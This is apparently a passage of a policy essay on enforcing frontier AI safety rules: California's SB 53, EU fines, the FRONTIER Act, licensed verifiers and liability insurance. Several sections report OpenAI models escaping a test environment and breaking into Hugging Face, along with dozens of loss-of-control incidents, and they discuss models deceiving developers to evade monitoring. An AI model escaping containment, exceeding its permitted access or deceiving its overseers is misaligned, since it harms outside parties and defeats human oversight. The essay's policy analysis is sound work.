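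The EU's fine works better because it rises with the company's revenue. The maximum fine, 3 per cent of a year's revenue, equals 36 per cent of a month's, so with certain detection it would deter any early release that raised one month's revenue by less than 36 per cent. If the Commission caught only half of violations, the fine would deter only releases that raised that month's revenue by less than 18 per cent. The Commission must also keep fines proportionate, and a fine of half the maximum would need twice the chance of detection to deter the same releases.

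All these results depend on the value of the head start. If a month's head start were worth $20 million, the daily fine would deter violations whenever the chance of detection was above two-thirds. A $1 million fine can be enough to enforce a duty that costs little to obey, such as publishing a framework, but it is far too small to make a company hold back a valuable model.

### The breach that California's law did not cover

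On 21 July 2026, more than six months after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The state said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury.** The breach hurt nobody.
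- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.
- **Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.** OpenAI did lose control, but without physical harm the event did not count.
- **A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** This requires no injury, but the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. It also must not occur in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

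Only the last of these is open to argument. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exclusion for evaluations as decisive, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. But the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and a hacking test is not obviously one of those. So if there was evidence of deception and of a materially greater risk, a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI had to report the breach. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) calls it "unclear" whether the breach met the threshold. Developers have 15 days to report, so the duty is of little use if lawyers can still dispute months later whether it applied.

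The gap came from a political compromise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made to meet opponents' objections. Legislators limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The first change excluded most near misses, from which aviation and nuclear regulators learn a lot.

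California therefore depended on what the companies chose to disclose. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed models escaping containment, and that their rivals may have had similar incidents without disclosing them. The public would not have learned of such incidents through SB 53 either, because developers report to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence.

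State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thought it was strong but did not consider the work finished. Pho reports that by September Wiener was saying the governor should have accepted his earlier bill, SB 1047.

The breach also weakens the main defence of such a light law, which is that it gathers evidence for better ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. They add that California must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. A law meant to gather evidence has a serious flaw if a company need not report one of the year's most informative incidents. The FRONTIER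 Act would largely fix this, because it counts loss of control as an incident even when nobody is hurt.

### Enforcement so far

The main legal action over the breach relies on laws not written for AI. In August, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

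California's suit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

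Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000. But California courts can also count violations by the number of people a company misled. In 2020, a judge counted about 275,000 violations in a case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants and fined the company $344 million, which an appeal court later reduced to about $302 million. OpenAI has far more than 275,000 customers, so the older law could cost it much more than SB 53 could.

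The suit also asks the court to take any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations and to order changes to its practices. Taking the profits would remove the gain without anyone having to choose the right fine. But a court may take years to decide the case, and by then OpenAI will have long since replaced the models involved.

Bonta's office is still monitoring compliance with SB 53, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January.

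The European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines since 2 August 2026. It must send a company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before fining it, so a fine in the first few months would have been unusually quick. Companies also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

### Persuasion first, then heavier sanctions

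In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite describe an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base, where most cases should end, by trying to persuade the company to comply. If the company does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil fine, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and finally permanent revocation. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

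Persuasion takes few resources, and it works on companies that want to obey but have misunderstood a rule or made a mistake. Punishing them at once can make them defensive and turn every inspection into a legal dispute. A company that would rather cheat responds to persuasion only because a penalty may follow. If the only penalty is closing the company, officials will hardly ever use it, and the company knows this, so regulators also need milder penalties to make the threat believable.

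By this standard, California's SB 53 lacks the upper part of the pyramid. The attorney general can warn a developer and then sue for up to $1 million, but the law gives nobody the power to suspend a model. The EU has more steps. The Commission can begin with a structured dialogue and make a company's promises binding. It can then request specific measures, impose a fine, or require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The FRONTIER Act also escalates gradually, from a verifier's recommendations to daily fines, court orders, emergency orders and prison.

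Suspension may deter more than money because its cost rises with the value of the model. Suppose each month of suspension costs a developer as much as releasing a month early earned it. If *p* is the chance of detection and *m* is the length of the suspension in months, the value of a month appears on both sides of the deterrence condition and cancels out, leaving

*p* × *m* > 1.

If breaking a rule gains a company one month of revenue from a model, a regulator that catches half of violations would need to suspend the model for just over two months to deter it, whether a month is worth $20 million or $2 billion. A 90-day suspension would deter the violation if the chance of detection were above one-third. The regulator would not have to estimate the gain in dollars, which the company knows much better. Unlike a fine, suspension also takes away the lead that the violator gained over its rivals.

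A fine is still necessary to make a company obey the suspension. The FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day would cost the invented developer $300 million over 30 days, more than the $200 million the new model earns. But if the order covered models that brought in all the developer's revenue, about $66 million a day, defying it could be cheaper than obeying. The bill's criminal penalty matters more in that case, because anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years, and an executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

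A suspension order is hard to use because hospitals, banks and many other customers may depend on the model. The FRONTIER Act makes an order easier to use by letting the Secretary restrict particular users, purposes or means of access, so a hospital might keep a model while anonymous users lost it. However, the Secretary could issue an order only for an imminent catastrophic risk and would have to lift it once the risk had passed. The power would therefore not deter a developer from skipping a test on a model it believed to be safe.

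The pyramid's deeper limit in frontier AI is that a catastrophe could happen before the regulator reaches the second step. Ayres and Braithwaite assume that a regulator and a company will deal with each other many times, so that a failed warning can lead to a fine next time. A regulator can sensibly start with persuasion when paperwork is late or a framework is vague, but it must be able to start near the top of the pyramid when a model is escaping control.

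### California's next bills

California legislators introduced two bills on 7 December 2026 that would add much of what SB 53 lacks. AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require developers to report incidents like those of the summer within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.

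AB 1 would also have the state assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators voluntarily, but a company that chooses its own evaluators can choose lenient ones. State evaluators would also make violations more likely to be detected, which would make fines more effective.

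Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bill would lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. The new threshold matches the EU's for systemic risk and would cover many more models, though the strictest duties would still apply only to the large spenders.

SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would go much further by regulating the pace of development. As Mowshowitz describes it, the bill would cap the share of computing power that a developer can use for AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make developers wait before using a new model to build the next one. The state could change the limits over time and might eventually cap the speed of progress. According to White, developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between safety and progress,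 independent evaluators would check the reports, and the Office of Emergency Services could limit a model's release.

Combining these limits makes sense. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, raising the share of computing power for safety helped much less alone than together with a limit on capability research. But if the limit is a cap on the share of computing power, a company that doubles its total can do twice as much capability research without changing the share, and frontier developers have been buying chips rapidly. An absolute limit would avoid this problem but would be harder to set, and it would become outdated as methods grew more efficient.

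Both bills include penalties, and Bonta's department co-sponsors both. Mowshowitz supports the bills, though he says he would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year earlier because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. That fear is still reasonable. Under AB 1, the state would mostly monitor and intervene in emergencies, while under SB 27 it would decide how fast a whole technology should advance. The state would need much more expertise to do that well.

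### State or federal authority

One of the better arguments for leaving frontier AI to Congress is that a limit California set on developers would affect everyone who uses their models, most of whom cannot vote in the state. The federal government also has intelligence about foreign threats and can issue one order for the whole country. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork, and developers already face different deadlines for reporting the same incident.

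States defend their AI laws by pointing out that Congress has not passed one. When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that Congress ought to pass similar legislation but had been "unwilling", the Springfield Business Journal reported. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so laws in those three states can work much like a national standard. Complying with several state laws is also less costly than it sounds, because a company can usually meet the shortest deadline everywhere, and SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own.

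The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI regulation without waiting for a new law. Under an executive order, states that did not comply could lose broadband funding, Government Technology reported. California Attorney General Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in objecting when the Federal Communications Commission explored overriding state AI laws, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

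Congress has a much clearer power to override, or preempt, state law. A draft of the Great American AI Act would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it, and the next Congress begins on 3 January.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan says the preemption targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It would probably also block AB 1's provisions on evaluators and reporting deadlines. SB 27's limits on computing power might survive, even if its monthly reports did not, because the limits do not clearly fall within any of the three areas. States could still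 apply general laws that do not target AI developers, and a suit like Bonta's could probably continue.

The bill would also keep states involved in enforcement. Participating state attorneys general would receive incident reports and could sue for the federal fines, but their cases would have to wait if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations. This is a good arrangement because a company would find it harder to win over many possible enforcers of one national standard than a single department in Washington. However, only one official would hold the emergency power, and states could not use it themselves if that official was slow or unwilling to act.

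Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what replaces the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would bring daily fines, licensed verifiers and emergency orders, all of which SB 53 lacks. If the federal system were weak or understaffed, a three-year ban on state rules would leave the public less protected than it is now. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid that danger but would keep some of the differences between state laws that developers complain about.

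### When penalties discourage honest reports

Most of these laws depend on developers reporting their own failures, and a heavy penalty gives them a reason not to. Suppose a developer breaks its safety framework and an incident follows that SB 53 requires it to report. If it reports the incident, it could be fined $1 million for breaking the framework. If it hides the incident, it risks that fine and another $1 million for failing to report. But if the state has a one-in-five chance of finding out, the expected penalty for hiding the incident is $400,000, less than half of what the developer could pay for reporting it.

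Making the original fine larger would increase the temptation to conceal. To encourage honest reporting, the penalty after a report must be less than the penalty for concealment multiplied by the chance of detection. If that chance is one in five, the penalty for concealment must be more than five times the penalty after a report. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines would help because they would build up for as long as the company failed to report. After 100 days, the fines could reach $100 million, or $20 million on average at the same chance of detection.

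Aviation regulators rely more on leniency. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. If someone reports an accidental violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not penalize them for it, even if it learns of the violation another way. Deliberate violations and crimes do not qualify. An AI regulator could offer similar protection for prompt and complete reports, while still punishing recklessness and requiring the developer to fix the problem.

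Confidentiality also makes honesty less risky for companies. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records and requires the state to publish an anonymous summary each year from 2027. This gives the public less information about each company but may give the regulator more about the industry. Companies can still worry that a report will help somebody sue them under another law, as California has sued OpenAI. Some may conclude from that case that admitting incidents is dangerous. Others may decide that partial disclosure is the greater risk, because Bonta stresses in his complaint that OpenAI acknowledged more incidents to investigators than it disclosed.

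Leniency for developers that report their own incidents works best when the regulator has other ways to learn of them. A developer with an embedded evaluator has little chance of hiding a serious incident for long, so it has more reason to report the incident first in exchange for a reduced penalty.

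## Licensed private verifiers paid by developers

A regulator that wants to learn about incidents developers don't report needs experts close to the companies, and governments employ few such experts. Under one proposal, the government would license private organisations to do this work and make developers pay for it. It would then supervise a few verifiers instead of every model.

### How a regulatory market works

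Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this arrangement a regulatory market. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as keeping a particular kind of accident below some rate, without prescribing how to achieve it. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods would achieve the outcome. Each developer must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch later. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, checks compliance and penalises violations. The government watches the results and takes away the licence of any regulator that is too lax.

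Competition gives private regulators a reason to find better methods. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball quotes Hadfield and Clark, who expect these regulators to compete on cost and efficiency and to build new monitoring tools that may use AI.

The government has less to do, but it still has to know whether the private regulators are achieving the outcome. That is fairly easy for frequent harms, since a regulator whose clients' products keep injuring people will stand out. But a regulator that is lax about catastrophes could go many years without one, so the government would have to judge its methods instead of its results. That would take scarce expertise, as supervising a FINRA for AI would.

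### Ball's voluntary version

Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission licenses several private bodies. A developer that joins must meet the standards of the body it chooses and undergo a yearly audit. In return, nobody can sue it in tort, the law of wrongful injury, over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

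Ball compares frontier models to the telephone network, whose operators do not have to compensate victims of phone fraud. He also fears that judges and juries without special knowledge of AI would otherwise set the first AI safety standards case by case. The comparison is imperfect because a model could supply much of the skill that a would-be poisoner lacks, while a phone line adds little to a fraudster's skill. A developer can also train its model to refuse.

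Ball's safe harbor would not protect developers from lawsuits over their own accidents. Ball gives the example of an OpenAI model that escapes from a test environment and starts defrauding strangers. A year later, OpenAI's models did escape and broke into Hugging Face, and the safe harbor would not have protected OpenAI.

A voluntary scheme appeals most to developers that fear lawsuits over misuse. A developer that expects to win those lawsuits has little reason to join, however dangerous its models are. Hadfield accepts voluntary schemes for everyday risks such as unreliable business software, but she argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that verification of catastrophic risk must be mandatory.

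### Auditing promises and judging risk

An auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, while an independent verification organization (IVO) judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company can therefore keep every promise in its framework and still fail the IVO's assessment. Suppose the framework requires two days of tests on whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. An auditor who finds records of those tests will pass the company, but an IVO could conclude that two days is too short.

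Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 that check whether a company complies with its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass them. Hadfield compares an IVO's work to an independent crash test of the product.

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill on frontier AI, treats risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody can yet calculate that risk reliably. The definition also allows a large enough benefit to justify almost any danger, and developers will readily give high estimates of the benefits.

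An audit is also easier to check than an IVO's judgement about risk, although that judgement matters more. A second auditor can count the days of testing from the records, but two competent verifiers could honestly disagree about whether a risk is acceptable, so it is harder to prove that an IVO was too lenient.

### What the laws and bills provide

The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed a broader safe harbor than Ball's. Certification of a model or application by a private body would have given its developer, and companies using it, a defence against any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified driving system but puts its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could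 not sue the company or the developer.

The bill's author agreed to weaken the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. Legislators later dropped the presumption too, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes hiring an IVO voluntary and makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in court. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an IVO. Developers may pay their IVO a market fee, but the fee can't depend on the result.

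A companion law, AB 1405, requires California to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian standard.

Connecticut will test the idea on a small scale. Its Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations to verify compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, and a policy institute will evaluate the results, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). A certificate would help a company in court but not fully protect it. The state's SB 5 also rewards AI users that the department approves, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The law presumes that they comply with consumer protection and privacy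 rules, and gives them at least ten days to fix a problem before the state acts. The test should show something about how verifiers treat paying clients, but probably little about catastrophic risk.

Virginia has so far ordered only a study. A state commission will recommend how to license verifiers, and legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*.

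The FRONTIER Act goes furthest, because it would require every very large developer to hire an IVO and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO would assess internal use of models as well as public releases. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to get a finding softened first. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then have a week to say whether that response was adequate.

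An IVO would have to refer imminent catastrophic risks within 72 hours and file another report within seven days if new information undermined an earlier one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were of the AI industry.

The bill is weakest when an IVO finds a serious problem that isn't an imminent catastrophe. It would fine a developer that refused access or failed to respond, but it has no specific fine for one that responds by declining to fix the problem. The government's detailed rules might require a fix in some cases. Otherwise, the main pressure would come from the published summary of the report.

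| Scheme | Must developers hire a verifier? | Legal reward | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, first version | No | Defence against injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | Abandoned |
| California SB 813, final version | No | An audit counts as evidence but does not decide the case | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut pilot | No | A certificate helps in court | Up to five verifiers allowed |
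| Virginia HB 797 | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Commission study |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if very large | None | Not law |

### What a safe harbor rewards

The law professor Gabriel Weil objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that a safe harbor narrows a company's safety work. A developer that might have to pay for harm has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, whereas a safe harbor gives it a reason to take only the precautions required to qualify.

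Suppose a developer's engineers think of a precaution that is not in the verifier's standard. It would cost $5 million and prevent an average of $20 million of harm from misuse. If courts would make the company pay for that harm, taking the precaution would save it $15 million on average. With a safe harbor, the company would spend $5 million and save nothing. The verifier could add the precaution to its standard, but only if it learned of it, and the company would have no financial reason to mention it.

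This loss is greatest for harms small enough for a developer to pay for, because the threat of a lawsuit deters those best. A company that can't pay for a catastrophe already ignores much of its cost, so a shield removes less deterrence. A safe harbor would therefore do less damage if it covered only the largest harms, but voters would find it hard to accept a law that protected a company only after a disaster.

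The final version of SB 813 is a better compromise because a careful developer can show the court its audit, and a victim can still argue that the audit missed something. However, developers have less reason to join if they can still be sued.

### Why paying clients get lenient verifiers

The FRONTIER Act gives developers no safe harbor, but it has them choose and pay their own IVOs. Weil thinks this arrangement alone would push verifiers towards leniency, because IVOs want repeat business and developers can shop around for a lenient one. Competition would then reward low standards instead of good methods.

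Weil cites the credit-rating industry before the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent. Banks selling mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could switch to another agency if a rating was too low. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities given that rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

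Those downgrades do not prove that the fees were to blame, because the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. An earlier change in who paid the agencies gives better evidence. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers, and the difference disappeared once both did.

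Competition can make the problem worse. Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Developers know much better than motorists which testers are lenient, so the same pressure could easily be stronger in AI.

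Supporters of private verification reply that a verifier also has a reputation to protect. The Transparency Coalition cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But clients were slow to leave. Most had stayed with Andersen after it paid a $7 million penalty in 2001, months before Enron failed, over misleading audits of another company, Waste Management.

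### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent teams that repeated the measurements found that 59 per cent did.

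Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial of 473 plants, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
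- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (the typical variation in emissions between plants), with the worst polluters making most of the reductions. The drop in pollution matters more for AI policy because it shows that honest reports changed what the companies did.

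The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It also had an advantage that AI verifiers lack, because an engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again. Repeat checks on AI systems would work best for specific findings, such as whether a safeguard blocks a known attack. Repeating an overall judgement about catastrophic risk would show whether two verifiers agree, but not which is right.

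### Remedies for leniency

**Revoking licences.** The FRONTIER Act and SB 813 both allow this, but the threat is weak when a verifier has few clients. Suppose a verifier has *n* equally valuable clients and risks losing one of them, with probability *q*, if it writes a strict report. If it writes a lenient one, the government finds out with probability *p* and takes away its licence, which costs it all *n* clients. A verifier that cares only about money will be strict if

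*p* × *n* > *q*.

Suppose a verifier that is strict with a client loses that client half the time. A verifier with ten clients will then be strict as long as the government detects more than 5 per cent of lenient reports. The government must detect more than 30 per cent if three verifiers share five developers equally, and more than 50 per cent if a verifier has only one client. Adding verifiers raises the required detection rate because each has fewer clients to lose. A verifier would have more reason to be careful if it had other work that depended on its licence or reputation.

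Governments also hesitate to close a firm that is hard to replace. Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms. In 2005, US prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, partly because they feared that an indictment would leave only three.

In Ball's version, if the government revoked a private body's licence, every developer it had certified would lose its safe harbor, so developers would have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax. But because there are so few developers, revoking one licence could remove the protection from much of the industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Officials might therefore be reluctant to do it.

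Under the FRONTIER Act's more precise rule, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a good reason to document the problems they find. It could also encourage them to protect themselves by recommending every precaution they can think of, which would make the important recommendations harder to find.

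A small expert staff could supervise more verification work than it could do itself, though it would need to be good enough to recognise a bad assessment. Weil therefore goes too far in arguing that the government is unlikely to police verifiers well, on the grounds that an agency able to judge their work would have little need of them. The risk of a check can discipline an auditor even when most reports go unchecked, and the Gujarat trial rechecked only some of the measurements. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings.

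If the regulator assigns verifiers to developers, a verifier can't win its next contract by being lenient. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would assign an agency to rate each new security of certain kinds. The final law only ordered a study, and the government never adopted the system. An administration could abuse the power to assign verifiers by giving a hostile one to a developer it disliked or a friendly one to an ally. Choosing by lottery among qualified verifiers would reduce that danger.

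Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund that pays the verifiers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), Anthropic's 2026 policy framework suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. But pooling achieves little if developers still choose their verifiers, because verifiers would still want to be chosen. SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result has the same limitation, since a developer can reward a lenient verifier with the next year's contract. Pooled funding should therefore be combined with assigning verifiers to developers, as it was in Gujarat.

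**Rotation.** The European Union generally makes large listed companies change their audit firm after ten years. Research by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) gives some support for rotation. Across nearly 17,000 inspections of factories that supply global brands, inspectors recorded fewer violations when members of the team had visited the factory before. Familiarity may have made them lenient, though factories may also have improved between visits. In frontier AI, a new verifier might need months to understand a company's systems, and there may be only two or three candidates to rotate between. Keeping the same verifier but changing the people in charge would lose less knowledge. US law requires a similar change of a company's lead audit partner every five years.

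**Liability for false reports.** Verifiers would have more reason to be strict if they had to compensate people harmed by a model they had wrongly approved. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that wrote a careless report would mainly risk losing its licence.

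Without this protection, there might be no verifiers, because few would accept unlimited liability. In July 2010 Congress made it easier to sue credit-rating agencies over ratings in the official documents for new securities. The agencies refused to let issuers use their ratings in those documents, and the public market for securities backed by loans froze until the SEC waived the requirement to include the ratings. A verifier also couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so most of its liability could never be collected. If a verifier issued a reckless report, courts could instead fine it several times its fee before anyone got hurt. The verifier could pay that fine, and it would still be large enough to matter.

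A verifier's independence also depends on its staff. Many qualified people will have worked for frontier developers and may still own shares in them. Ball suggests making staff sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background. That limit would be hard to meet at first, because few people have learned to test frontier models outside the industry.

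Of these remedies, assignment combined with pooled fees and repeat checks has the strongest evidence. It would also cost frontier developers very little compared with what they spend on training. Weil prefers having insurers do the verifying, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk.

### How many verifiers are there?

Nobody has published a reliable count of organisations that could do an IVO's job, but the number is clearly small. In 2025 Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, told California legislators that probably only a handful had the necessary expertise, and named itself as one of them. Hadfield, who helped develop the IVO model with colleagues at Fathom, names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among the "few small outfits" doing the strongest independent testing. These testers rely on whatever access they can negotiate with developers. Four industry groups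 that were opposing a bill on auditors went further, calling the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, but supporters of auditing describe it similarly.

Hadfield expects a legal requirement to attract money and talent to verification, since developers would have to pay for work that now depends largely on their goodwill. This is plausible for routine testing but less certain for judgements about catastrophic risk because, as she acknowledges, researchers still can't say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. New firms could grow quickly by selling unreliable assessments, and the developers paying for them would have little reason to complain.

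The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage by not requiring a very large developer to hire an IVO until at least a year after the government has licensed the first one with room for a client. Companies would not have to buy a service that doesn't exist, but the duty would never begin if no organisation qualified.

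## Liability insurers as regulators

Unlike a verifier, a liability insurer has to pay claims if it underestimates the risk a developer poses. But it pays only what the developer legally owes. Weil and Arnold (2025) pointed this out to a Californian working group on frontier AI, warning that insurance probably won't work unless developers are legally liable for harm. A company that owes nothing for a harm has no reason to insure against it.

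### How victims can sue today

Most American victims of an AI system would have to rely on tort law, which state courts develop case by case. They can claim negligence, meaning that the developer's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm, or that the model was a defective product. Both are hard to prove when nobody can fully explain the system's decisions. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many tort scholars think victims ordinarily won't be able to prove either claim. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, says it is particularly hard to show that the harm was foreseeable and to trace it to something a person did. If a criminal used a model to write malware, the victim might never learn that AI was involved.

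Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm even if it had been careful. Courts already apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* Weil argues that they should treat frontier AI development the same way. Victims would still have to prove what caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Geistfeld objects that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off. Many already have health or property insurance, and if companies insured the same injuries again and raised prices to cover it, the added cost could outweigh the gain in safety. This objection is reasonable for customers but much weaker for people who don't buy from the developer, because they don't pay its prices.

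Contracts also limit what customers can recover from developers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers' terms are similar, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Developers make an exception for copyright claims. These terms don't bind outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

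Courts are also slow. In 1994 a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Appeals lasted until 2008, when the Supreme Court limited the award to about $500 million. A frontier developer would replace its models many times in the 19 years between the spill and that ruling.

Near misses are even harder for courts to handle, because compensation depends on the damage done. Weil would have judges add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe the developer risked. Suppose, for illustration, that a type of failure causes a $1 trillion catastrophe once for every hundred near misses. Adding $10 billion to the award for each near miss would make developers pay for the whole risk, and the largest could afford it. But a court would have to estimate how many near misses occur for each catastrophe, and the Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should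 rarely exceed nine times the compensation.

### A policy from assessment to renewal

An insurer can act sooner than a court because it sets its terms before anything goes wrong. Before offering a developer liability cover, it might assess the risk by looking at how much computing power the developer uses for training, how its models did in safety tests and who uses them. It could also pay outside experts to test the models again. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco company that insures AI agents, requires customers to obtain a certificate under its own safety standard, with outside tests every quarter.

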